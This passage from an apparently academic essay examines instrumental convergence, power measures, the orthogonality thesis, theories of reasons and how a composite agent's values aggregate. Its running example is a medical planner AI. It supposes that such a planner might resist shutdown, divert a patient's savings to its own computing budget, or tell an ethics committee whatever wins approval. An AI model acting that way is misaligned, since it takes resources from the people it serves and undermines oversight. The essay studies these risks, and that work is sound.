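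Turner and colleagues also define the power an agent has in a state $s$:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions $R$, $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards, and $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change the reward for the state it is already in, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average. If each ending's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and being on with two treatments to choose from has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

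This measure resembles empowerment, except that it averages over goals, so it depends on which goals go into the average. If $\mathcal D$ gives probability 1 to goals that reward only the off state, then the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real systems would seek power, and they leave it to later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

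### Instrumental divergence

Gallow objects that the usual argument confuses what would be useful to have with what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their plans, but few try to earn it because of the drawbacks of trying. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to improve its own mind first. Claiming that such drawbacks would be trivial for a superintelligence assumes something about its desires, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want.

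To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligence with random desires. How much it likes each possible world is drawn independently, with the same average for every world and equal chances of falling above or below that average by any given amount. It may also care about its own actions, so it could prefer to keep calculating digits of pi rather than pause to seize atoms it could use for the calculation. Given any two one-off actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either.

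Gallow does find some biases. The agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance, at least if its desires follow a normal distribution. In many simple decisions it also leans towards keeping its present desires, because with different ones it might later choose something it now dislikes. Finally, it leans towards choices that lead to more choices, which is consistent with the count in the table above.

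But the action that leads to more choices may not be the one most likely to keep the agent alive. Suppose the agent can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same offer again each time it survives. Many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins by stopping, so an agent with random desires will probably play. In the planner's case, staying on was favoured because it led to more of the tree's endings, and a different tree could have favoured shutdown.

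These biases can also conflict. In an exchange with critics, Gallow observed that plans for gaining power are more numerous than others but leave more to chance, and admitted having no idea which effect would be stronger. Gallow told those who objected to drawing desires at random that they should propose a better distribution. That request is reasonable, but it is a problem for both sides, since nobody has shown that training an AI system resembles drawing its desires at random.

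The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the fullest reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which assumes less about the distribution of utility functions. Swapping utilities between outcomes mustn't change how likely a utility function is, every region of possible utility functions must have nonzero probability, and the agent must care about something. Tarsney defines one situation as giving an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose a situation that offers everything another does and more. If that situation's range is wider in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

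This applies to information and approximately to survival, because an agent that survives can usually get much the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. It applies less exactly to money. Gallow had already remarked that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting, like the claim that free birthday candles are useful. Tarsney answers that an agent would accept some risk of a bad outcome to gain power that is greater in every respect, which is a substantive prediction about behaviour.

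Real options are rarely nested like this, though, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what a random agent will probably choose. Which of two options gives an agent more power can depend on how many of the possible outcomes it likes. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one to 1/4, leaving each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better with the first option, which lets it avoid that outcome for certain rather than with probability 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome rather than 1/9.

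The exception is an agent that could gain nearly complete control. Agents with almost any goal have reason to seek such control, because it would let them bring about almost any outcome, unless gaining it would require a large sacrifice or they already expect to do very well without it. Tarsney thinks convergence would predict more about a system in that position than about one among many rivals of similar strength.

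Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this way of counting. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland has a hundred possible endings and there are two treatments, entering Dreamland is optimal for 100 of every 102 rearrangements. If this count predicts what agents will do, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would see a hundred ways of counting sheep as much like being off, then the original count doesn't predict that agents will resist shutdown.

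Thorstad adds that rearranging someone's values reveals little about what she is likely to do. A person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but it doesn't follow that she came close to being a robber.

This seems right as a criticism of counting, but it weakens the resource model much less, because that model doesn't rely on counting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show what follows if an agent cares too little about a region. Whether a real system would care too little depends on how people build and train it. Thorstad also argues that stories of catastrophe need a far stronger claim than convergence, namely that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept part of this in a reply to their critics, noting that countries also seek power but don't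 usually obliterate every competitor.

Other critics question particular steps. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes the claim that rational agents preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it never means failing to take the means to a goal the agent has. The argument works if rationality only requires that an agent's means fit its goals at each moment. It is less persuasive for a planner that ranks its future policies by its present utility function, because such a planner would use that function to evaluate losing its goal before letting that happen. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need to explain what it means for resources or survival to "promote" a goal.

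Researchers have also begun to look for convergence in trained systems. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines a language model at successive stages of training and treats the thesis as conditional on a system's abilities and goals. According to the paper, the philosophical criticism doesn't remove the safety concern but changes what evidence researchers need.

### Taylor's measure of intelligence

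If some achievements help with most goals, perhaps we could use them to measure intelligence without favouring any goal. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in August 2025 that an agent is intelligent, roughly, to the extent that it tends to achieve these "convergent instrumental goals". A paperclip maker can be intelligent even if it makes no staples. A capable paperclip maker and a capable staple maker would both be good at harnessing energy, and an observer could compare them on that. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, gives a poor score to an agent that is very good at pursuing something other than reward.

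Taylor offered the definition as a rough one and had doubts about it. It may depend on the idealised picture of an agent as something that maximises a utility function, which might not fit a mouse. The score can also vary with the goal. An agent that wants to die as fast as possible will gather very little energy, however well it plans, and a very impatient agent won't invest in anything that pays off later. Some goals might raise the score instead, such as a taste for building unusual arrangements of matter that happens to lead to new physics. (This fits her "obliqueness" thesis, that intelligence and goals are not fully independent.)

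Another objection is that convergent goals matter only over several steps. Resources are useful because an agent can use them later, but it can show intelligence in a single step, such as by answering a hard question. Taylor replied that longer tasks matter more, since inventing a technology takes many steps. She also noted that scoring single answers for accuracy would rate a system that deliberately answers wrongly as unintelligent, the kind of mistake her definition was meant to avoid.

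Her measure could help someone compare two planners before buying one, but it would be a bad guide to what the planner should do. A planner might well score higher by moving the patient's savings into its own computing budget.

### Resources inside a whole

Suppose the patient has $60,000. The money could pay for a carer at home, who would give her two more independent years without lengthening her life, or for computing, which would let the planner find a treatment that adds one year of life, though not an independent one. A planner that values only years of life should spend the money on computing. If the patient puts a weight of $w$ on independent years and $1-w$ on added years of life, the carer is worth $2w$ to her and the computing $1-w$, so she should prefer the carer if $w$ is above 1/3. A planner that gave independence some weight, but less than 1/3, would still spend the money on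 computing, much as an agent in the resource model strips a region it cares about only slightly.

The patient and planner together still have the money, but the patient can no longer spend it on a carer. Similarly, a larger budget would help a firm's purchasing department under almost any purchasing policy, but the money has to come from the other departments.

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) gives a reason to expect such conflicts. Designers and users impose ends on an AI system at several levels, from the hardware and the trained model to the service and the institution that runs it, and these ends can conflict. Whether a part needs something depends on the end someone has set for it. More computing, for example, may be essential to the planner's forecasts but of little use to the patient.

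The two may also differ in how single-mindedly they pursue resources. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises convergence arguments for assuming one overriding goal, which evolved creatures such as people don't have. A patient with many loosely connected wishes will probably stop accumulating money sooner than a planner built to maximise one number.

The planner can gain some useful things without taking anything from the patient. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the order, and this doesn't reduce anyone else's power. Information is often like this, since the patient and the planner can both use the same test result. But savings that one of them spends are no longer available to the other, so if they want different things from the money, the patient loses whatever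 power the planner gains.

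## Would a superintelligence discover the right values by reasoning?

The patient and her planner would have nothing to fight over if there were a right way to spend her savings and the planner could work out what it was. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, describes the view that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally as surprisingly common. An argument for it needs three premises:

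1. There are reasons for action that don't depend on anyone's desires.
2. A superintelligence would find out what they are.
3. Finding out would move it to act on them.

The first premise might be enough to define a best action for a superintelligence without the values of the agent it belongs to, if objective reasons settled the choice between treatments A and B. The other two premises concern whether the superintelligence would find that action and take it. Someone could therefore believe in objective reasons and still expect a superintelligence to ignore them.

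### Do reasons depend on desires?

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1979) argued in *Internal and external reasons* that the first premise is probably false. He distinguished two interpretations of sentences like "she has a reason to take this medicine". On the internal interpretation, the sentence is true only if taking the medicine would serve some motive she has, while on the external interpretation it can be true whatever her motives are.

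A person's internal reasons can differ from what they feel like doing. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin. The man thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. Williams also counts loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as motives, and deliberation can change them. For example, a patient who imagined life in a nursing home in more detail might lose her dread of it. A planner could therefore know better than she does what she has reason to do.

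But suppose she needs a medicine and has no interest in her health. She has made no mistake about the facts, and she couldn't come to care by deliberating from anything else she wants. Williams accepts that she has no internal reason to take it. He adds that we seldom know a case is like this, since we usually suspect that at some level the person wants to be well.

Williams's argument against external reasons uses Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insists that there is a reason for him to join the army, though he hates everything about military life. Williams argues that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts, and family honour can't explain anything Owen does while he cares nothing for it. If Owen came to believe that it is a reason and then enlisted, he would by then care about family honour and so have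 an internal reason.

The family must therefore mean that Owen would come to care if he deliberated correctly, whatever he cared about before. But if his existing motives could lead him to care, he already had an internal reason, and if they couldn't, he has no motive from which to start deliberating. A planner that values only years of life is in the same position when someone urges it to respect the patient's independence.

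The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) describes two readings of this argument and finds a weakness in each. On the usual reading, Williams relies on the claim that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, which many philosophers deny. On the other reading, a reason is by definition an explanation of what the agent would do if she were well informed and deliberated soundly. But a reason might instead explain why the action is good, and that explanation needn't mention her motives.

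Critics of Williams also point to reasons for belief. If there is strong evidence that a man's wife is cheating on him, he has a reason to believe it, even if he doesn't want to. Accepting such reasons for beliefs but not for actions may seem arbitrary. One reply is that belief by its nature aims at truth, while action aims at satisfying some desire.

Derek Parfit defended objective reasons in *On What Matters*. Sobel's *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* sets out the argument Parfit considered decisive, which is that theories that base reasons on desires are false because they can't account for the reason everyone has now to avoid future agony. Parfit's best-known illustration is a man who cares about pain as most people do, except when it will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, but Parfit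 thought his preference was irrational.

Sobel accepts that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony but disputes the claim that desire-based theories can't account for that reason. One reply is that agony partly consists in desperately wanting a feeling to stop. The man will have that desire on Tuesday, and a desire-based theory could count his future desires along with his present ones.

Parfit's argument, even if it is right, concerns a person's own agony. A planner that can't suffer would need another reason to care about anyone else's. Knowing that agony is bad also doesn't settle how many years of life a year of independence is worth.

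Michael Smith's view falls between these two. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith rejects Parfit's arguments for objectivism and against subjectivism. He thinks a person's reasons depend on what she would want if she were fully informed and had resolved the conflicts among her desires. He is optimistic that under those conditions everyone would end up with the same desires, whatever they wanted at the start. If so, reasons would depend on desires, but not on any particular person's.

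Another philosopher, Richard Joyce, objects that the desires people reach by reasoning depend on the desires they start with. This objection seems stronger for AI systems than for people. Most people have many desires that overlap and conflict, so they have a lot to resolve. A planner that aims only to maximize years of life and another that aims only to maximize years of independent living have no internal conflicts, and more information about the treatments won't make them agree.

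### Knowing what is right and acting on it

Even if there are moral truths, they might not give everyone a reason to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philippa Foot denied in 1972 that if an action is wrong, there must be a reason not to do it. If she was right, a planner could discover every moral truth and still have no reason to change its plans.

A planner could also recognise a reason without being motivated to act on it, as people do when they know they should phone their mother and don't. A superintelligent planner could presumably learn to predict which moral arguments would convince a hospital's ethics committee, but it might use this skill only to get its plans approved.

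Some philosophers would reply that such a planner doesn't really make moral judgements, because anyone who sincerely judges that she has a reason is at least slightly moved by it. This reply defends the third premise but makes the second harder to defend, because if moral knowledge includes motivation, a system could be brilliant at prediction and planning without having any moral knowledge.

Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis in a similar way. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at planning but lack the ability to understand them fully, or have other desires strong enough to override the motivation. Bostrom also suggests that an agent might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. This is why his thesis is about intelligence and not rationality. The man who ignores future Tuesdays may be irrational,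 but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

His defence works partly because he defines intelligence as skill at planning. A system that outperforms experts at virtually all tasks would presumably be good at moral philosophy, at least as a task. The second premise is therefore fairly plausible if there are objective reasons and people can find arguments for them, but the third is much more doubtful.

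### The weak and strong forms of orthogonality

In its weak form, the orthogonality thesis claims only that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal *can exist*. Armstrong admits that even this claim needs restrictions. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, because an agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals that are too complex to use, because an agent can't function if it needs twenty years to check what its goal is, or five planets' worth of material to write it down.

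For the rest, Armstrong imagines a designer like AIXI, with unlimited resources, that wants some goal G achieved in the real world. It could build the most effective real agent possible for pursuing G. Anyone who says that no efficient agent could have G must then accept some surprising consequences:

- This designer would fail.
- A human society that worked on the problem for a million years would also fail.
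- No course of training and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with that goal.
- A rich human society that was determined to achieve G itself would be unable to do so.

Armstrong thinks the last of these contradicts everything we know about human nature. People have pursued an enormous range of aims, and his examples include saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants".

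Someone who believes in objective reasons could object that AIXI accepts whatever reward it receives, while a real superintelligence might question its goal. But they would then have to explain why no designer, however capable, could build a superintelligence that didn't. The weak form therefore seems likely to be true. If it is, reasoning well doesn't guarantee good values, though it might still make them more likely.

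The strong form of the thesis claims that building an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal involves no special difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguished the two forms, supports this with a thought experiment. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning. Its program would be roughly as long as the code for intelligence plus the code for the goal.

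Neither form implies that the AI systems people actually build are equally likely to have any goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend the claim about possibility but then rely on a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship. Relying on the stronger claim can exaggerate the chance of hostile AI, since training and competition may produce some goals far more often than others.

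*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects a "practical version" of the thesis because it would mean that education can't make people morally better. But Williams's account of deliberation suggests how education could do this for people who already care about others. A student who learns what famine is like may give more to charity because she already didn't want people to starve. The same lesson may have no effect on an agent that doesn't care whether people starve.

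### Could it question its own goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that superintelligent AI would escape human control assumes a general intelligence like ours but greater. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, assumes only skill at finding means to a given end. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a general superintelligence should be able to as well. In that case, the orthogonality thesis may not apply to the systems that people fear.

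Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. Writers on AI risk expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but they don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. If the program can reason about its power supply, they see no reason why it couldn't also reason about whether the game matters.

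In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. For example, more intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it, but if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the answer is no whenever the promise doesn't affect its games.

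To revise its final goal, an agent also needs a standard for comparing goals, and Häggström argues that it would use the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser would therefore nearly always remain one. One exception is if a more powerful AI promises to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it meets if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

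Häggström acknowledges some circularity here, because he assumes that stable goals of this kind are possible. They would be impossible if an objective morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and learning it compelled the agent to obey it. He calls the combination of these three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true but doesn't rule it out.

Müller and Cannon seem right that a superintelligence could examine its goal, and Häggström seems right that it would need a standard to do so. People can judge one of their concerns by the others. A planner that wants only years of life has no other concern by which to judge that one. It would have to find a standard outside its own motives, which Williams thought impossible.

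### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

A real planner might not start with such a definite goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "maximise paperclips" leaves many questions open, such as whether a paperclip still counts if there is no paper left to clip. "Years of life" similarly leaves open whether a year in a coma or a freezer counts. Designers can't answer every such question in advance, so the planner would have to learn what its goal is.

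Petersen argues that a planner could learn its goals by using coherence as the standard of correctness, meaning how well an agent's goals fit with each other and with its beliefs. For example, someone who wants to be happy makes that vague aim more precise by working out what happiness would involve for her. The standard used to learn goals might seem to be the planner's real goal, but coherence can guide this process and is too formal to be a goal itself.

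Coherence alone doesn't make an agent ethical. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a perfectly coherent Caligula could try to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen therefore adds some beliefs about identity that he expects any superintelligence to have.

He begins with the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she might hire thugs to drag her there. This looks more like two people at war than one person with a coherent plan, since a coherent agent cooperates with its future selves.

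For software that can copy itself, a future self is not sharply distinct from a descendant with the same goal. Petersen argues that the system is connected in a similar way to the people who designed it. The paperclip maximiser would interpret its goal by asking why they wanted paperclips, and would conclude that it should make useful ones. The designers' goals are not sharply distinct from other people's either, so it would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

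The step back to the designers is the least convincing. An agent that wants its successors to share its goal has a reason to influence them, but this doesn't give it a reason to adopt its makers' goals. People know that evolution shaped their desires by favouring those who had more children, and they still use contraception. Petersen makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely described piece of wire. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

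### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor's 2024 obliqueness thesis is that an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but that different agents' values don't all converge. It therefore differs from both orthogonality, which treats intelligence and goals as independent, and full convergence. The thesis doesn't require moral truths or an agent that cares about its designers' wishes.

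One of her arguments starts from bounded rationality. Because real agents have limited computing power, the less intelligent ones tend to have inconsistent preferences, and they have reason to fix the inconsistencies as they become more intelligent. Suppose a planner prefers treatment A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it would pay a dollar for each switch to a treatment it prefers, it could switch three times and end up with the treatment it started with, having lost three dollars.

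A cleverer planner would notice that its three preferences form a circle and would reverse one of them. Depending on which one it reversed, its ranking would become A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. Greater intelligence gives it a reason to break the circle, but no reason to reverse one preference rather than another.

Taylor finds a similar pattern in logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Its probabilities become more consistent with each other over time, but different versions of the algorithm can settle on different probabilities for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. Taylor sees no clean way to divide such a system into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed.

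Taylor's other main argument concerns changes in an agent's ontology, its account of what kinds of things exist. Suppose the planner values the patient's survival and then learns to scan her brain and run a copy on a computer. If the planner's new science has no concept of "the same person", the planner must decide whether the copy's years count as the patient's. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating old values into new concepts, and says she would change her mind about this argument if someone found one.

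Such changes don't always matter, though. Learning quantum mechanics rarely changes a student's friendships or taste in music, but losing a belief in God can change what a person lives for. This suggests the effect depends on whether an agent's goals rely on the concept it gave up.

Taylor's arguments count against the strong form of orthogonality more than the weak one. She guesses that intelligence and values are almost diagonal, only about three degrees off, but admits that it is unclear what the number measures. Häggström, drawing on comments from Armstrong, pictures the disagreement in terms of an agent's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. The goal could come to rest almost anywhere if orthogonality is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. There might also be several resting places, in which case designers would need to start the agent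 with a goal that would drift to a good one.

### Would competition favour some goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, proposes a direction for the change. The essay, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality. But it argues that agents that value intelligence itself will tend to outcompete the others. A paperclip maximiser has to keep translating "paperclip" into new concepts as its science changes, and it has to resist improvements that would alter its goal. An agent that values intelligence avoids some of these difficulties.

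The essay considers the objection that a paperclip maximiser could also do science and gather resources for now, as convergent instrumental goals. Its reply is that the question is whether the maximiser's motives would survive long reflection and competition. How much this matters depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose one agent's resources grow by 10% a year and the cost of translation reduces another's growth to 9.9%. The first would have about 2.5 times as much as the second after 1,000 years, and nearly 9,000 times as much after 10,000 years.

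The competition might end well before that. The essay's author regards this as the central difficulty, since a system with a crude goal could win early and then prevent any rival from arising. He or she replies that even a sole ruler would need great intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats. That seems true, but the ruler could need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. It could maintain only as much as those tasks required and turn everything else into paperclips.

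A reader objected that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents, such as ants, might beat a few clever ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future and would lose if they were. Another problem is that competition doesn't always reward intelligence. Hospitals would choose planners based on what the hospitals want, just as breeders have preserved flat faces that make it hard for dogs to breathe.

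The objection that the author takes most seriously is that value is fragile, so a future that abandoned human values might contain nothing worthwhile. The author concedes that specifically human values are fragile, but doubts that only human brains can lead to understanding or beauty. This reply assumes that understanding and beauty are valuable, which the argument from competition can't establish. Even if agents that love intelligence win and become common, it doesn't follow that what they do is best.

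The author also lists evidence that would count against the theory. For example, increasingly capable models might keep their literal training goals even as their concepts changed, or agents with narrow goals might regularly beat agents that sought more intelligence.

### What would happen to the patient's preferences?

If the selection argument is right, the planner would probably spend the patient's $60,000 on computing, because it would value its own intelligence as an end in itself. It would treat her wish for a carer only as an obstacle or a bargaining position. If Taylor is right, becoming more intelligent would also change the patient's values, so a planner that served her present wishes might choose differently from one that served her idealised preferences.

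Petersen's ethical superintelligence would take her wishes into account along with everyone else's, so it might send the money to a malaria clinic. His argument therefore still makes the best action depend on the values of a very large number of people. On Smith's view, her dread of nursing homes would matter only if fully informed people would all want it to matter in a case like hers.

On Williams's view, her preferences have a more secure place in her own decisions, because her reasons come from her motives even when she is mistaken about how to serve them. But the planner is an agent too, so her wishes would give it a reason to act only if helping her served one of its own motives.

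If objective values exist and the planner follows them, the result could be much worse for her. Häggström recounts a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so everyone would die. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe becomes hedonium.

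An objective morality might instead require the planner to respect each patient's informed choice. That rule would hold regardless of what anyone wanted, but the planner couldn't apply it without knowing what this patient wanted. It would have to choose B for her and A for someone who would accept living in a nursing home to live longer.

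## Does an agent made of other agents have values of its own?

The best action for a component can depend on the values of the whole only if the whole has values. If the planner wants nothing except what the patient wants, the pair's values are hers. The case is harder if the planner wants as many years of life as possible and the patient cares only about years she can live independently. They will end up with treatment A or treatment B, but it doesn't follow that the pair wants anything.

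### When a group behaves like one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues test whether a group is an agent by checking whether treating it as one predicts its behaviour. This test needs a safeguard, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same number makes every action optimal, so it fits any group, even ten strangers in a lift, and predicts nothing. To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent *non-trivial* only if it would change its policy in some different circumstances. They prove that a non-trivial agent can't emerge from members who would each keep the same policy whatever changed around them, provided the description of the group includes every detail the members act on.

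How a group makes decisions also matters. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from some pollution at home and suffers from the world's total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared the errors in these predictions with the errors in a forecast that pollution would stay the same.

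| How each country decides | Error, country as one agent | Error, no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report how strongly they feel and pay for any loss their report causes others. The simulation is a proof of concept with simple utility functions, but it shows that the same people can form something like an agent under one voting rule and not under another. If a patient and a planner tossed a coin every morning to decide who was in charge, they would be hard to predict as one agent, even if each was easy to predict alone.

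### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose the pair does behave like a single agent. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that its values must then take a particular form, given three premises:

1. Each member's preferences among gambles maximise expected utility.
2. The whole's preferences do too, using the same probabilities.
3. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the whole.

The whole's utility function is then a weighted sum of its members' (plus a constant, which makes no difference to any choice):

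$$U_{\text{whole}}(o) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(o)$$

The third premise means that the whole's expected utility depends only on its members' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each member's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities for the two gambles, and the same must be true of the whole. Both conditions can hold for every pair of gambles only if the whole's expected utility is a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. These premises allow negative weights, but a further premise, that the whole prefers whatever all its members prefer, rules them out.

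Let $w$ be the weight on years of life, which the planner cares about, and $1-w$ the weight on independent years, which the patient cares about. The pair's scores are:

$$A:\; 12w + 4(1-w) = 4 + 8w \qquad\qquad B:\; 8w + 7(1-w) = 7 + w$$

A is the best option only when $w$ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. The threshold is the same for a single patient who cares about both things, since that patient switches to B when the weight on independent years passes 4/7. Here, the two concerns belong to two agents.

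The theorem doesn't determine $w$. A pair that ignores either the planner or the patient still satisfies the premises. The weights also depend on the units of each member's utility, and those units are arbitrary. With equal weights, A scores 8 and B scores 7.5. If the patient reports all her utilities doubled, A scores 10 and B scores 11, so the pair switches to B, the treatment she prefers. Nobody could detect the exaggeration from her choices, because she would choose the same things either way.

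Harsanyi thought that people could compare utilities by imagining an equal chance of being in anyone's position, with that person's tastes. We can at least imagine this for two patients who share a planner, but it is much less clear what an equal chance of being the planner would mean, especially if the planner has no experiences.

Another difficulty, which the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967, concerns fairness. At $w = 3/7$ both treatments score about 7.4, and so does tossing a coin between them. The patient and the planner might both think the coin fairer than letting either of them decide, but an agent that maximises expected utility can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Someone who finds this objection convincing can give up the second premise for wholes, but then the whole's values need not be a weighted sum.

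### When the members expect different things

Harsanyi also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show what changes when people's probabilities differ. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour.

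If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. But no agent with fixed weights would carry it out. With a weight below 1/3 on Alice's utility, the robot gives everything to Bob. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it splits the cake, and above 2/3 it gives everything to Alice. (At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 the robot is indifferent between two of these, but it still can't give both of them 27.)

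Critch and Russell prove that the weights in a Pareto-optimal policy must change as evidence comes in:

$$w_i(t) \;\propto\; w_i \times P_i(\text{observations so far})$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that member $i$'s prior gave to the robot's observations, given its actions. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, so Alice gets the cake. The robot must also judge what is good for each member by that member's own beliefs. Critch (2017) had derived both rules earlier that year in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. If the members share all their beliefs, the probabilities cancel, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

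The patient and the planner could make the same kind of bet. Suppose they start with equal weights and disagree about a blood test that has no bearing on either treatment. The planner is 80% sure that the result will be clear, and the patient is 80% sure that it won't. If the result is clear, $w$ rises to 0.8 and the pair chooses A. Otherwise, $w$ falls to 0.2 and the pair chooses B. Before the test, the planner expects 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.2 years of life, and the patient expects 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4 independent years. If they chose by coin toss, they would expect only 10 and 5.5.

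Over time, though, this rule favours whoever predicts better. Suppose the pair starts with a weight of only 0.1 on years of life, and then seven events occur that the planner had each given a probability of 80% and the patient 60%. Each event multiplies the ratio of the planner's weight to the patient's by 4/3, so after the seventh the weight on years of life has passed 3/7. The pair now ranks A first, although neither the treatments nor what the patient wants has changed.

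This result depends on the strong assumption that each member knows what the other believes and still doesn't change her mind. A patient who knew that her planner was superintelligent would presumably adopt most of its forecasts, and the weights would then stop changing. Critch and Russell also acknowledge that the members must remain willing to uphold the contract after the policy's bets are settled, and they leave for later work the case in which members keep some control over the system.

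### Groups that disagree with their members

In Harsanyi's theorem, the whole's opinion of a treatment depends only on its members' opinions of that treatment. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that many groups can't work like this. He starts from a paradox that legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in how courts vote. In one of his examples, a court must find a defendant liable if and only if he caused an injury and had a duty of care.

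| | Caused the injury? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

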